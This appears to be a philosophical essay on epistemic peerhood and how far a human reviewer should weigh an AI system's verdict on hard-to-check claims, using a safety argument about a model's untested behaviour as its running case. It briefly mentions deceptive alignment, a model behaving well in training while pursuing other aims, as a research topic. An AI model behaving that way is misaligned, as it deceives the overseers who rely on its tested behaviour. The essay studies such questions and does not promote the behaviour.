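# Epistemic peerhood and trust between humans and AI systems on hard-to-check claims

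## Hard-to-check claims and the evidence another judge provides

The epistemology of disagreement studies how a person should respond on learning that someone else has considered the same question and reached a different answer. Philosophers developed it with human judges in mind, such as two doctors or two historians. AI systems now give verdicts too, and people have to decide how far to move towards them. That decision can wait if someone can look up, compute or test the answer, but it is hard when no such check is coming.

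Suppose a company has trained a model that behaved well in all its tests, and a researcher there has written a four-page argument that it will keep behaving well in situations the tests did not cover. A human reviewer reads the argument and finds it sound, meaning that its premises hold up and make its conclusion likely. An AI system other than the model under review reads the same argument and judges it flawed. The reviewer rereads it and still thinks it works. No experiment will settle the matter before the company has to decide.

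*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses the term "inner alignment" for making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that its good behaviour carries over from situations people can check to ones they can't. More tests don't settle whether it will carry over, because they only add situations people can check. Some situations can't be tested safely at all. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that nobody can safely put a sufficiently advanced system where it could do serious harm and then watch whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins such as honesty, so they need an argument that the stand-in tracks what they care about.

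### What makes a claim hard to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls research "number go up" when people judge its results by a clear metric. For example, researchers might claim that a change to a training method lowers a model's cross-entropy loss on internet text, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Anyone with enough computing power can check this claim by training a model with and without the change and comparing the losses.

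Normal science has established tests, though no single number to judge results by. One of Carlsmith's examples is the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models become notably misaligned after fine-tuning (further training) on insecure code. A sceptic can check this by fine-tuning another model. People may still disagree about why it happens, but the rival explanations usually lead to further predictions that can also be tested. Carlsmith puts mathematics in this category too, because mathematicians are good at telling whether a proof is correct, even without a computer checking it.

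That leaves conceptual research, which people evaluate by "just thinking about it". They argue and come to a view, but no answer becomes available afterwards to check it against. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He also includes much of the work on AI safety, such as threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). At the time the reviewer has to judge it, the claim that the company's model will behave well outside its tests also belongs in this category.

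The division depends on how a result is evaluated, not on how clever its author had to be. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could evaluate it by its predictions and its mathematics. The four-page argument might be quite routine work, but that wouldn't make it any easier to check.

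A hard-to-check claim is one that no currently available test, proof or observation would settle with reasonable effort, so people must judge it mainly by argument. There may well be a fact about how the model will behave, and years of use might reveal it, but the reviewer has to judge now. Claims can also become easier to check. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive alignment (a model's behaving well in training while it has other aims) were once purely theoretical, and that researchers can now test some of them because models have become capable enough.

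How hard a claim is to check is a matter of degree. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often have to rely on existing data, so their claims are harder to check than chemists' claims. A single document can also contain both easy and hard claims. The four pages might cite twenty experiments that someone could repeat, but nobody can use repetition to check the inference from those results to untested situations. The reviewer and the AI system presumably disagree about that inference.

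Humans don't have an impressive record on hard-to-check claims. Carlsmith thinks human reflection gives some signal, and he notes that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right. But he also sees widespread, stubborn disagreement, much more than in the empirical sciences. So when the reviewer and the AI system disagree, the reviewer can't just assume that their own reading is right and the AI system's is wrong.

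### Credence and the two kinds of evidence

"Finds it sound" and "judges it flawed" are coarse descriptions. A more precise one gives the judge's credence, or degree of belief, which philosophers express as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8 might lower it to 0.4 after reading a worse forecast. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses an updated forecast to make the point that such a drop does not reflect badly on the believer, because the old credence may have been perfectly rational on the old evidence. Suppose the reviewer's credence that the argument is sound is also 0.8.

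The forecast is first-order evidence, meaning evidence that bears directly on the question. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps are first-order evidence, and she correctly concludes that they show she has enough. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether she judged the gauges and maps correctly, not on how much fuel she has.

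The pilot's altitude gives only her a reason to doubt her own reasoning. Someone on the ground looking at the same dials could ignore it. Similarly, a reviewer might learn that they had read the four pages at the end of a fourteen-hour day. That would be a reason for the reviewer to hesitate, but not for a colleague who read the pages when rested.

Philosophers disagree about whether Aisha should become less sure about the fuel. Flying on over the Pacific as if nothing had happened looks reckless. But her gauges still support her conclusion, and some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, hold that she should keep basing her belief about the fuel on the gauges, whatever she comes to think of her own reasoning. It would be odd, though, for Aisha to be confident that she has enough fuel while thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support that belief.

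Aisha's case also illustrates reliability, the proportion of a judge's verdicts on a given kind of question that are correct. Pilots at that altitude have a reliability of 0.5, which on a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A judge can have one without the other. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A doctor who gets nine diagnoses in ten right but feels certain of all ten is reliable but overconfident.

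Measuring reliability or calibration directly requires a list of right answers, which hard-to-check claims don't supply. The nearest thing to a measurement for the reviewer's situation is in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a project of the AI safety group Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic. The team collected 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, on subjects that include philosophy and the risks of advanced AI, and compared experts' ratings of the arguments with AI models' ratings. That comparison makes up 60% of the index, and the rest comes from tests of logical consistency and of reasoning about decision theory. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. The team puts the practical ceiling at about 91 because the human ratings are noisy. The largest part of the score therefore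 measures agreement with a few experts, one of whom rated nearly all the arguments, and doesn't measure how often those experts are right.

### Why a verdict is evidence at all

The simplest reason for the reviewer to give weight to the AI system's verdict is that it can be evidence in the same way a thermometer reading is. Chen and Worsnip argue in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that when any reliable source, whether a person or an instrument, indicates something, that is some first-order evidence for it. On this view, the reviewer can take the verdict into account without first deciding whether the AI system has beliefs.

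A little arithmetic shows how much such a verdict could weigh. Suppose that on arguments of this kind the AI system returns the correct verdict 70% of the time, equally often for sound arguments and flawed ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. Then a verdict of "flawed" is 7/3 times as likely if the argument is flawed as it is if the argument is sound. Writing r for the AI system's reliability, the rule for a verdict of "flawed" is

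new odds of soundness = old odds × (1 − r)/r.

The reviewer's credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 3/7 gives odds of 12 to 7, or a credence of about 0.63. With r at 0.5 the odds don't change, because the AI system's judgment is then no more informative than a coin toss. With r at 0.9 the credence falls to about 0.31. The AI system doesn't have to be as good a judge as the reviewer to make a difference. A well-calibrated reviewer is right about 80% of the time when at 0.8, yet a judge who is right only 70% of the time still lowers that confidence considerably. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, and it would be different if both had learned to make the same mistakes from the same books.

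The verdict could be evidence that the argument is sound or that the model will go on behaving well, and these are different claims. Chen and Worsnip give a parallel case. Sherlock Holmes, an extremely reliable detective, looks over a murder scene with you and tells you that the evidence strongly supports the priest's guilt, but he doesn't say that the priest did it. His remark is ordinary first-order evidence about what the evidence supports, and it bears on the priest's guilt only through that. On Chen and Worsnip's definition, this makes it higher-order evidence with respect to the priest's guilt. They define higher-order evidence with respect to a claim as evidence about whether belief in the claim is rational or well supported, and any bearing it has on the claim, in its higher-order role, comes through what it shows about that rationality or support.

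So the AI system's verdict is direct evidence about whether the argument is sound, but only indirect evidence about how the model will behave. The indirect evidence is weaker than it may look, because flawed arguments often have true conclusions. A reviewer who came to accept the verdict would lose one reason to expect good behaviour and return to whatever they thought before reading the four pages, without gaining a reason to expect bad behaviour.

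The verdict is also evidence about the reviewer's reasoning. If a judge of comparable quality has read the same pages and reached the opposite conclusion, the reviewer may have misread them, much as Aisha may have misread her gauges. Chen and Worsnip show that this argument assumes that both judges have the same evidence, that neither is more likely to reason badly, and that the evidence permits only one rational response. Even with those assumptions, the argument supports less than one might expect, since reasoning badly about a claim is no sign that the claim is false. The thermometer-style argument needs only a judge who does better than chance. Someone who agrees with Lasonen-Aarnio about Aisha, and holds that doubts about one's own reasoning shouldn't affect the belief itself, must therefore still count the AI system's verdict as evidence about the claim.

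### When the argument is already on the table

There is an obvious reply on the reviewer's behalf. They have read the argument. They don't need a thermometer reading, because they can look at the thing itself. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives this reply a precise form. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, experts notice the arguments, and the experts come to believe the claims. An expert's belief is evidence because one can reason back along that chain, from the belief to some argument, and from the argument to the truth. But someone who already has the whole argument in hand, and can follow it, learns nothing more from the far end of the chain:

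P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

His example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is on. If we know only that it is night, we should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, we should say 90% whether or not we also know that it is night, which is what it means for the sprinkler to "screen off" the night.

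If screening off were complete, the reviewer could disregard the AI system's verdict and attend only to its reasons. In part that is good advice. If the AI system names the step that it judges faulty, the reviewer can go and look at that step, and a clear enough mistake needs no authority behind it. (The opposite verdict would give the reviewer less to work with. "No flaws found" points to nothing that anyone can inspect.)

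But Yudkowsky himself says that reliance on authority never quite disappears, and both of his reasons apply especially strongly to hard-to-check claims. First, a good judge is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, which a reviewer can't learn from the text alone. Second, when nobody can reduce a step to mathematics, weighing it may take intuitions that come only with long experience. Very little in a proof rests on such intuitions, but nearly everything in the four pages does, because the question is how strongly good behaviour in tests supports good behaviour elsewhere. Two careful readers can examine that step and weigh it differently. Their opinions would be nearly irrelevant if there were an experiment, but without one they are a large share of the available evidence. Carlsmith accordingly holds that evidence about the process behind a piece of work matters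 more as people become less able to evaluate the work itself.

An AI system's reliability is also hardest to assess on hard-to-check claims. There is reason to fear that a strong record on checkable tasks won't carry over to them. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is even roughly right, training will have most improved the skills that the reviewer could have checked anyway. Cooper and colleagues also say that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats good judgement in domains with poor or non-existent feedback as a condition for handing important work over to AI systems.

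Three questions about the reviewer and the AI system are easy to confuse: how well the AI system judges such arguments compared with the reviewer, how anyone could know this without a list of right answers, and what the reviewer ought to believe and do given what they are in a position to know. The AI system might be a much better judge than the reviewer while nobody has good grounds for thinking so. In that case, a reviewer who gives its judgment little weight could be reasoning well and still end up wrong. What the reviewer believes also doesn't settle what they should do. A reviewer whose confidence in the argument falls from 0.8 to 0.63 still thinks it more likely sound than not, but might hold the model back anyway, because a month's delay would harm the company far less than a release that goes badly wrong.

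## What makes someone an epistemic peer

How much the AI system's verdict should trouble the reviewer depends partly on how good a judge it is compared with the reviewer. The reviewer has a reason to defer to a judge who is clearly better placed, and a reason to trust their own view over that of a judge who is clearly worse placed. It is harder to know how to respond to a judge who is neither, whom philosophers call an epistemic peer. Philosophers define the term in different ways, and whether the AI system could be the reviewer's peer depends partly on the definition.

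Gary Gutting introduced the term "epistemic peer" in 1982, in a book about religious belief and scepticism. He called people epistemic peers if they are alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". An epistemic virtue is a quality that helps someone get at the truth. *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* (Betts, 2023) quotes Gutting's view that it seems foolish simply to prefer one's own intuitions to those of apparent peers.

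Virtues alone don't make two people equally well placed. A juror who slept through half the trial is in a worse position than an equally honest and intelligent juror who listened. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, adds evidence to the definition. Two people are epistemic peers with respect to a question if and only if

1. they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments bearing on it, and
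2. they are equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

Each condition for epistemic peerhood rules out one kind of advantage. The familiarity condition requires more than having the evidence, because someone who has studied a file closely has an advantage over someone who has skimmed it. The virtue condition covers traits such as objectivity, since a person who can't be objective about their own work has a reason to listen to someone who can.

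Kelly qualifies the definition in two footnotes. People are more objective or thoughtful about some subjects than others, so peers have to be equal in the virtues they show in the relevant domain. Whether they count as equal also depends on how finely one measures. Two people whose heights differ by two millimetres may be the same height by everyday standards. By a strict enough standard, perhaps nobody has a peer about anything, but Kelly thinks ordinary standards are often loose enough for people to count as equals.

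### Equal chances of being wrong

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines the term differently, without mentioning evidence or intelligence. Before you both judge a claim, you count someone as your peer about it if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement. You count them as your superior if you think they would be more likely than you to be right, and as your inferior if you think they would be less likely.

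The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Janice and Danny, who have done maths homework together for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the remaining 20%. Danny can count Janice as his peer on the next problem from these figures alone, without knowing how she reaches her answers.

Elga knows that his usage is unusual and briefly defends it. Suppose you think that, if you and a friend disagree about a claim, she is more likely to be mistaken than you are. However intelligent, honest and well informed she is, it would be odd to call her your peer on that claim.

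The phrase "should you disagree" may look like a detail, since two equally reliable judges would surely be equally likely to be right when they disagree. That is true if their reliability is exactly equal. When two judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference between their records must come from the questions on which they disagree:

A's reliability − B's reliability = rate of disagreement × (A's chance of being right in a disagreement − B's chance).

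People are rarely more than roughly equal in reliability, and a small difference can matter a lot when they seldom disagree. Suppose two judges agree on 99% of questions. Their reliability can't differ by more than one percentage point, so almost anyone would call them equally reliable, even though one of them could be right every time they disagree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is very confident that global warming is happening. This person thinks that Taylor, who knows the same facts about the expert consensus, is equally likely to judge the matter correctly. Asked what to think if Taylor turned out to deny it, they would still say that there was a better than 95% chance that Taylor was wrong. The encyclopedia calls Taylor a "likelihood peer" but not a "conditional peer". The two opinions are compatible because this person thinks it very unlikely that Taylor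 would deny it. (The encyclopedia's conditional peer is someone you assess after making up your own mind. Elga wants an assessment from before you thought the claim through, or at least one that sets your reasoning about it aside.)

In a passage Betts quotes, Ralph Wedgwood explains how the definition of a peer affects what you can conclude from a disagreement. If a peer is someone you thought was as likely as you to be right overall, then learning that they believe something you find clearly false may be a good reason to stop regarding them as a peer. But if a peer is someone you thought was as likely as you to be right even supposing you disagreed, you have already allowed for the disagreement and can't count it as a reason to demote them. Wedgwood adds that you will probably regard few people as peers in this second sense.

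### Four cases

The difference between Kelly's and Elga's definitions is easiest to see when two judges are equal in one respect but not another.

In King's *Disagreement* (2012), Fred and Frank disagree about whether an argument is valid. They have the same evidence, because the premises are on the blackboard in front of them. Fred is somewhat more intelligent and slightly better at logic in general, but they are equally good at the kind of logic this argument uses, which is about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Taken literally, Kelly's second condition requires equal general virtues, so they don't meet it. On Elga's definition they can still be peers, because Fred's extra ability makes no difference here. King thinks they are peers in the sense that matters. If Frank were also worse at this kind of logic, they wouldn't be peers on either definition.

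In another of King's examples, Scott and Tim are equally accurate for different reasons. Scott is better at logic and Tim is better at reading instruments, and these strengths balance out on the questions they work on. They are peers by Elga's standard. They are also peers by Kelly's if their virtues only have to match in total, but not if they have to match one by one. Kelly's first condition, which concerns evidence, is less open to interpretation. If Scott had read a report that Tim hadn't, they would fail it even if Tim's better judgment made their results equally accurate.

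Suppose two equally skilled doctors look at the same scan, one of them at the end of a night shift. A night without sleep doesn't make her less intelligent or thoughtful in general, so Kelly's conditions seem to hold. Tiredness could make her miss part of the scan, and so be less familiar with the evidence, but she could also see everything and still draw the wrong conclusion. Elga gives a similar example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one if you disagreed on a hot day, you should be 80% confident of it when that happens, whatever you think of her general ability.

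Suppose a friend is as good as you at arithmetic overall but often forgets to carry the 1s, and the problem at hand needs a lot of carrying. She isn't your peer on this problem in Elga's sense. On Kelly's definition, it depends on whether the relevant domain is arithmetic or long multiplication, and he treats the borders between domains as an empirical matter.

Elga's definition does better on these cases because, in a disagreement, people want to know who has probably made the mistake. But it doesn't help them find out. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how one should rate an advisor, a question he calls huge and difficult and says varies from field to field. Kelly's two conditions are more useful for this because they give people things to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer list, including background knowledge, time spent on the question and distractions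 while answering it. It notes that a shortfall on one item can be made up on another.

On either definition, then, whether someone is your peer depends on the topic or task. Elga points out that you might count someone as a peer about arithmetic but not about euthanasia, and King notes that a golf caddy with a lower IQ than yours may read a short putt better than you do. Peerhood also changes over time, even between a person and their former self. Elga imagines someone who rejects a philosophical theory they accepted years ago. How much their old opinion should count depends on whether they have since become sharper, learned something relevant or found a clear mistake in their old reasoning.

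### How rare peers are

If peers must have the same evidence and be equally able to assess it, there may be very few of them. Some philosophers hold that you must suspend judgment when you disagree with someone you have good reason to regard as a peer. On that view, if such disagreements were common, people would have to give up many of the opinions they care about most. King responds to this problem by arguing that peers are rare and that such disagreements are uncommon.

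His main example is a pair of philosophers, Mike and Keith, who have spent their careers studying what properties are. They had similar training, have published widely and have discussed their reasons with each other, and they still disagree. But the arguments they know overlap largely but not completely, so strictly speaking they don't have the same evidence. To have the same evidence, they would have to read the same books, go to the same conferences and log their hours of thinking until the logs match, as another pair in the paper does but hardly anyone does in real life.

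Even that is enough only if evidence consists only of arguments. If intuitions also count, the careful pair still don't have the same evidence, because you can tell someone about an intuition without giving it to them. Equal ability is also hard to find, since it can depend on logical skill, care, freedom from bias and background beliefs about which sources to trust. King limits his claim to questions where the evidence is at least moderately complex. Two students on the first day of an organic chemistry course might easily have the same evidence, because neither has much.

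King has some sympathy with the obvious objection that peers don't need to match exactly, but he thinks looser standards create a new problem. Suppose two detectives share all their evidence except the clue that proves the defendant's guilt, which only one of them has. By a loose standard they are peers, yet the detective with the clue can reasonably stay convinced when the other disagrees. So the looser the standard, the less obvious it is that disagreement with a peer should change anyone's mind. The two judges who agree on 99 questions out of 100 raise the same problem for rough equality in reliability.

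In most real disputes it is unclear who has the better evidence or judgment. King finds this worrying in itself, and he does not conclude that people can ignore disagreement. He suggests a principle for sceptics to build on: if you know that someone disagrees with you, and you have no reason to think yourself better placed to be right, your belief isn't rational. He calls the principle plausible but leaves open how often it applies.

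The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the same point with an analogy. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but often nobody can tell which is heavier. If a decision depended on who weighed more, not knowing would have the same effect on it as knowing that they weighed the same. This seems right, so the scarcity of exact peers gives you no reason to think that you are the better judge.

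Elga's definition can cover many of these unclear cases, because it depends on the chances you assign. If you have as much reason to doubt yourself as the other person, you will presumably think the two of you are equally likely to be wrong, so you already count them as a peer. The definition doesn't cover cases where you have no definite view of the other person's chances.

### Being a peer and having reason to think so

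Two people can be perfect peers without either having any reason to believe it. King imagines peers who hold opposite views but have never heard of each other. Since neither knows of the disagreement, it can't affect what either should believe. King therefore concentrates on cases where both people have good reason to think that they are peers and that they disagree. Elga notes that evidence can also mislead you into thinking that a wise advisor is foolish, and that it is then reasonable to rely on your assessment even though it is wrong. For this reason, he defines what it takes to count someone as a peer.

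Someone's own opinion about whether they are your peer can be evidence about whether they are. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, describes a case in which Tom has good reason to think that Jimmy is his peer, both on a philosophical question and on how their abilities compare. Jimmy disagrees with Tom on the philosophical question and then tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal." If Tom has to move towards a peer's opinion at all, he should become less sure that Jimmy is a peer. But then he has less reason to listen to Jimmy, including about whether they are peers. Gausselin thinks this is a serious problem for the view that peers must always move towards each other, and doubts that a better definition of "peer" would solve it. In practice, a modest remark is one piece of evidence among several, and Tom can check it against Jimmy's past work if there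 is a way to judge how good that work was.

### What people go by

People judge peerhood mainly by credentials, track record, quality of argument, and agreement on related questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar list from Alvin Goldman, who asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two experts to trust. His list also includes what other experts think and whether an expert has an interest in the outcome.

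A track record is the most direct of these, and it is weakened most when nobody can check the answers. Danny knows that Janice is his equal because someone marked their homework. Elga shows that you can't replace the marker by going through past disagreements and deciding for yourself who was right. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and compare notes, but never find out which horses won. If you assumed after each disagreement that you were probably right, you would eventually become extremely confident that you were the better judge, without having checked any of your judgments. A record on questions with known answers is still useful, but only to the extent that skill on those questions carries over to the one in dispute.

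Credentials are also weaker evidence of reliability when claims are hard to check, though less obviously so. A surgeon's qualifications are informative partly because people can see whether patients recover, and examiners have had many results to learn from. In a field without such results, examiners can only compare a candidate's judgment with their own. Their approval may still show that the candidate is careful and well read, but it is weaker evidence of how often the candidate is right. Agreement among other experts has a similar weakness if they all trained in the same place or read the same books.

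The quality of someone's arguments is more useful evidence, because you can credit a critic for spotting a clear mistake without knowing the answer. On harder steps, though, you have to assess the critic's reasoning with the same judgment that their verdict has put in doubt. People can also mistake a fluent argument for a sound one. You can consider a judge's interests even if nobody ever learns the right answer. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the release has a reason to lean towards judging an argument sound.

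That leaves agreement on connected questions. Elga thinks people mostly count as peers those who already share their views on such questions. This is sensible if the connected questions have known answers. A judge who has correctly predicted how several models would behave in new tests has shown skill relevant to assessing the four pages. If the connected questions are just as hard to check, agreement mostly shows that the other person thinks like you. Two friends who disagree about abortion and everything connected with it may have no common ground left for assessing each other.

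Betts adds that people use all this information badly. He argues that cognitive biases, systematic errors that people can't detect by introspection, distort judgments of peerhood so much that nobody should be confident of having identified a peer in a dispute they care about. These biases include the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality spreads to others, and confirmation bias, which affects how people read track records. He concludes that people in real disputes should look for advice outside the literature on peers. This goes further than his evidence requires. If you can't rate yourself and the other person accurately, you can't tell which of you is more reliable, but you still need some idea of how much weight to give the other person's view.

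### The reviewer and the AI system

The reviewer and the AI system have read the same four pages, which seems to partly meet Kelly's first condition, but they almost certainly have unequal evidence about whether the argument works. The reviewer may know how the company ran its tests and which results it left out. The AI system's training may have drawn on thousands of papers that the reviewer has never read. It isn't clear who has more of the evidence that matters.

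Kelly's second condition uses words like "thoughtfulness", which may not apply to an AI system at all. Leaving that aside, its abilities are probably a more extreme version of Scott and Tim's. It might catch every misquoted figure in the four pages but be poor at judging how far the test results support a prediction about untested situations. On a strict reading of Kelly's definition, the reviewer and the AI system are not peers. But on that reading the reviewer and a colleague probably aren't peers either, so the reviewer isn't entitled to ignore the AI system just because it isn't a peer.

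Under Elga's definition, the reviewer can ask a simpler question, ideally before reading the four pages: if the AI system and I reach opposite verdicts on an argument of this kind, which of us is more likely to be wrong? The answer would apply only to that kind of argument and that version of the system, so the reviewer would have to ask again after an update.

Suppose the reviewer gets 80% of such verdicts right, the AI system gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on about 38 arguments out of 100, and the reviewer would be right in about 63% of those disagreements. The AI system is the reviewer's inferior in Elga's sense, but not by enough for the reviewer to dismiss its verdict.

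If the two reliabilities stayed the same but the mistakes overlapped more, the reviewer and the AI system might disagree on only 10 arguments out of 100. The reviewer would still be right on 10 more arguments than the AI system, and that difference could only come from the disagreements. So the reviewer would be right in all 10, and the AI system's objections would be no reason for doubt. The reviewer can find out how often they disagree by comparing verdicts on past arguments, but finding out who tends to be right when they disagree requires knowing which of those arguments were sound.

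## Whether an AI system can be a peer at all

Suppose the reviewer somehow learned that the AI system judges such arguments correctly as often as they do, and that each is right in half of their disagreements. Some philosophers would still deny that the AI system is the reviewer's peer. They think a peer must be a thinker with views of its own, and that a record of correct verdicts can't make a machine such a thinker.

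Different philosophers stress different requirements. Together they make up this argument:

1. An epistemic peer must hold beliefs about the question.
2. It must grasp the reasons for those beliefs.
3. It must be able to defend its claims.
4. It must be answerable for its claims.
5. AI systems do none of these things.
6. So no AI system is an epistemic peer.

If peers must meet even one of the four requirements and AI systems don't meet it, then AI systems can't be peers. Someone who rejects this conclusion therefore has to argue, for each requirement, either that peers don't need to meet it or that AI systems meet it.

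*¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?* ("Is doxastic artificial intelligence an epistemic peer?"; Murcia Carbonell, 2024) brings most of these requirements together. "Doxastic" means "to do with belief", and Murcia Carbonell uses "doxastic AI" for systems whose outputs look like opinions, including ChatGPT and Google Maps. His main example is Javier, an experienced taxi driver taking a passenger to the airport, who works out the best route himself and checks it against Google Maps. His route and the software's usually match, so Javier treats the software as a peer, and Murcia Carbonell asks whether that is a mistake.

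He requires three things for peerhood: equal evidence, equal skill in assessing it, and full disclosure of evidence and arguments. He grants Google Maps equal evidence because traffic information is public, and Javier could get it by phoning another driver or listening to the news. This is generous, because Kelly's definition requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence, and Javier hasn't made those calls. He also grants it equal skill, as long as people judge skill by results, just as someone who finds a stack of clean plates can't tell whether a person or a dishwasher washed them. But he denies that an AI system can meet the disclosure condition, so he concludes that it can't be a peer.

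### Holding beliefs

Disagreement seems to require conflicting beliefs. If the AI system has no beliefs about the four pages, it seems the reviewer can't disagree with it.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current systems have no genuine mental states but notes that this isn't certain. Functionalists define mental states by what those states do, so they allow that machines could have them. Other philosophers have suggested that language models have states that resemble beliefs in some respects.

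Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are much surer that language models have no beliefs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one using those probabilities. They compare this to a walk across an enormous graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry probabilities learned from human writing. They see nothing in this process that separates true sentences from false ones. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which people accept plausible wording in place of evaluation and feel that they know something without having judged it.

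This is a fair description of how the text comes out, but it doesn't settle how the model arrives at the probabilities. A model might predict the next line of a proof by copying common phrasing or by working out what follows, and both would count as walks on the same graph. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so whether an answer is true has some influence on how likely the model is to give it. They can't do this for hard-to-check claims, so the worry about plausible wording is more serious for those claims.

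The reviewer may not have to decide whether the AI system has beliefs. Chen and Worsnip's comparison with instruments showed that a verdict can be evidence even if its source has no beliefs. Murcia Carbonell doesn't base his case on a lack of beliefs either, since he thinks a peer doesn't logically need mental states if its results are equivalent.

The reviewer does need the system's answers to have some of the stability that beliefs have. Murcia Carbonell objects that an AI system can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the reviewer submits the four pages ten times and gets "flawed" seven times and "sound" three times. No single answer counts as the system's opinion, but the reviewer could use the seven-to-three split. They could check how often arguments with similar splits were flawed in cases where people know the answer. That would give the reviewer a probability to compare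 with their own credence, even if the system has no credence.

### Grasping reasons

A judge can be right without knowing why. Murcia Carbonell illustrates this with John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise handle symbols without understanding them. Murcia Carbonell adds that a program might find a cancer on a scan as accurately as an experienced oncologist without knowing what the word "cancer" means. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) similarly holds that expertise requires understanding, which accurate predictions alone don't supply.

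The best reason to care about understanding is that it helps with unfamiliar cases. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can tell which changes would bring it down, while someone who has memorised a list of safe bridges can't. If the AI system has only learned what sound arguments usually look like, it might misjudge an unusual one. But this makes understanding valuable as a source of reliability, so if a system kept judging unusual arguments correctly, it would be odd to disqualify it as a peer for lacking understanding.

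Murcia Carbonell's stronger claim is that these systems simply return the popular opinion that best fits their data. He wrote this in April 2024, and the claim fits newer systems less well. On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, for example, models rate objections to short texts. A model that knew only which opinions are popular would have trouble telling good objections to a text from bad ones, so Claude Opus 5's score would be hard to explain by that knowledge alone. Claude Opus 5 might still have learned what experts tend to like without understanding why.

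Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven differences between human and machine judgment: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and values. A language model that reads "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript may miss the threat because it can't hear the speaker's voice or see their face. The software that cuts text into tokens might split "therapist" into "the rapist".

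Neither example gives the reviewer much of an advantage. The reviewer also has only text to go on, and a strange split of a word at the input doesn't show that the model misreads the word later. The difference in experience looks more relevant. A reviewer who has watched three earlier models misbehave after release may know better how far tests can mislead, whereas the AI system has at most read about such cases. That could make the reviewer better at judging whether test results will hold in untested situations. But a human colleague who had never worked on a release would have the same disadvantage, and nobody would say that this colleague couldn't be a peer in principle.

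### Defending a claim

Murcia Carbonell bases most of his case on disclosure, which he compares to card players showing their hands, revealing whether anyone was bluffing. In his view an AI system can't do this, because nobody can trace how a deep-learning system reached its output, which evidence it used or how it weighed that evidence. Its output also blends the recorded behaviour of very many people, so it isn't clear whose view a user is seeing. He adds that when users ask such a system for its sources, it offers a different answer, calls its answers suggestions or appeals to the authority of a source.

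The complaint about sources is out of date. Many systems now search documents and link to what they find, and since late 2024 developers have trained models to work through problems in writing before they answer. An AI system can now object that the four pages treat twenty very similar tests as independent, quote the sentence where this happens and respond when the reviewer disputes it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that connecting a model to documents makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable, yet the documents still give the reviewer something to check. Google Maps can't argue for a route in this way, so it is a poor example of what other AI systems can do.

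It is still hard to tell how an AI system reached its verdict, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that led there. Murcia Carbonell accepts that a professor can treat the philosopher David Hume, who died in 1776, as a peer, because Hume's books record how he came to his views. A reader can't tell from an AI system's text whether it records how the system came to its view. However, people's explanations of their own beliefs have a similar weakness, since introspection doesn't reveal the biases that Betts describes. People still treat colleagues as peers without demanding proof that their stated reasons were the real ones.

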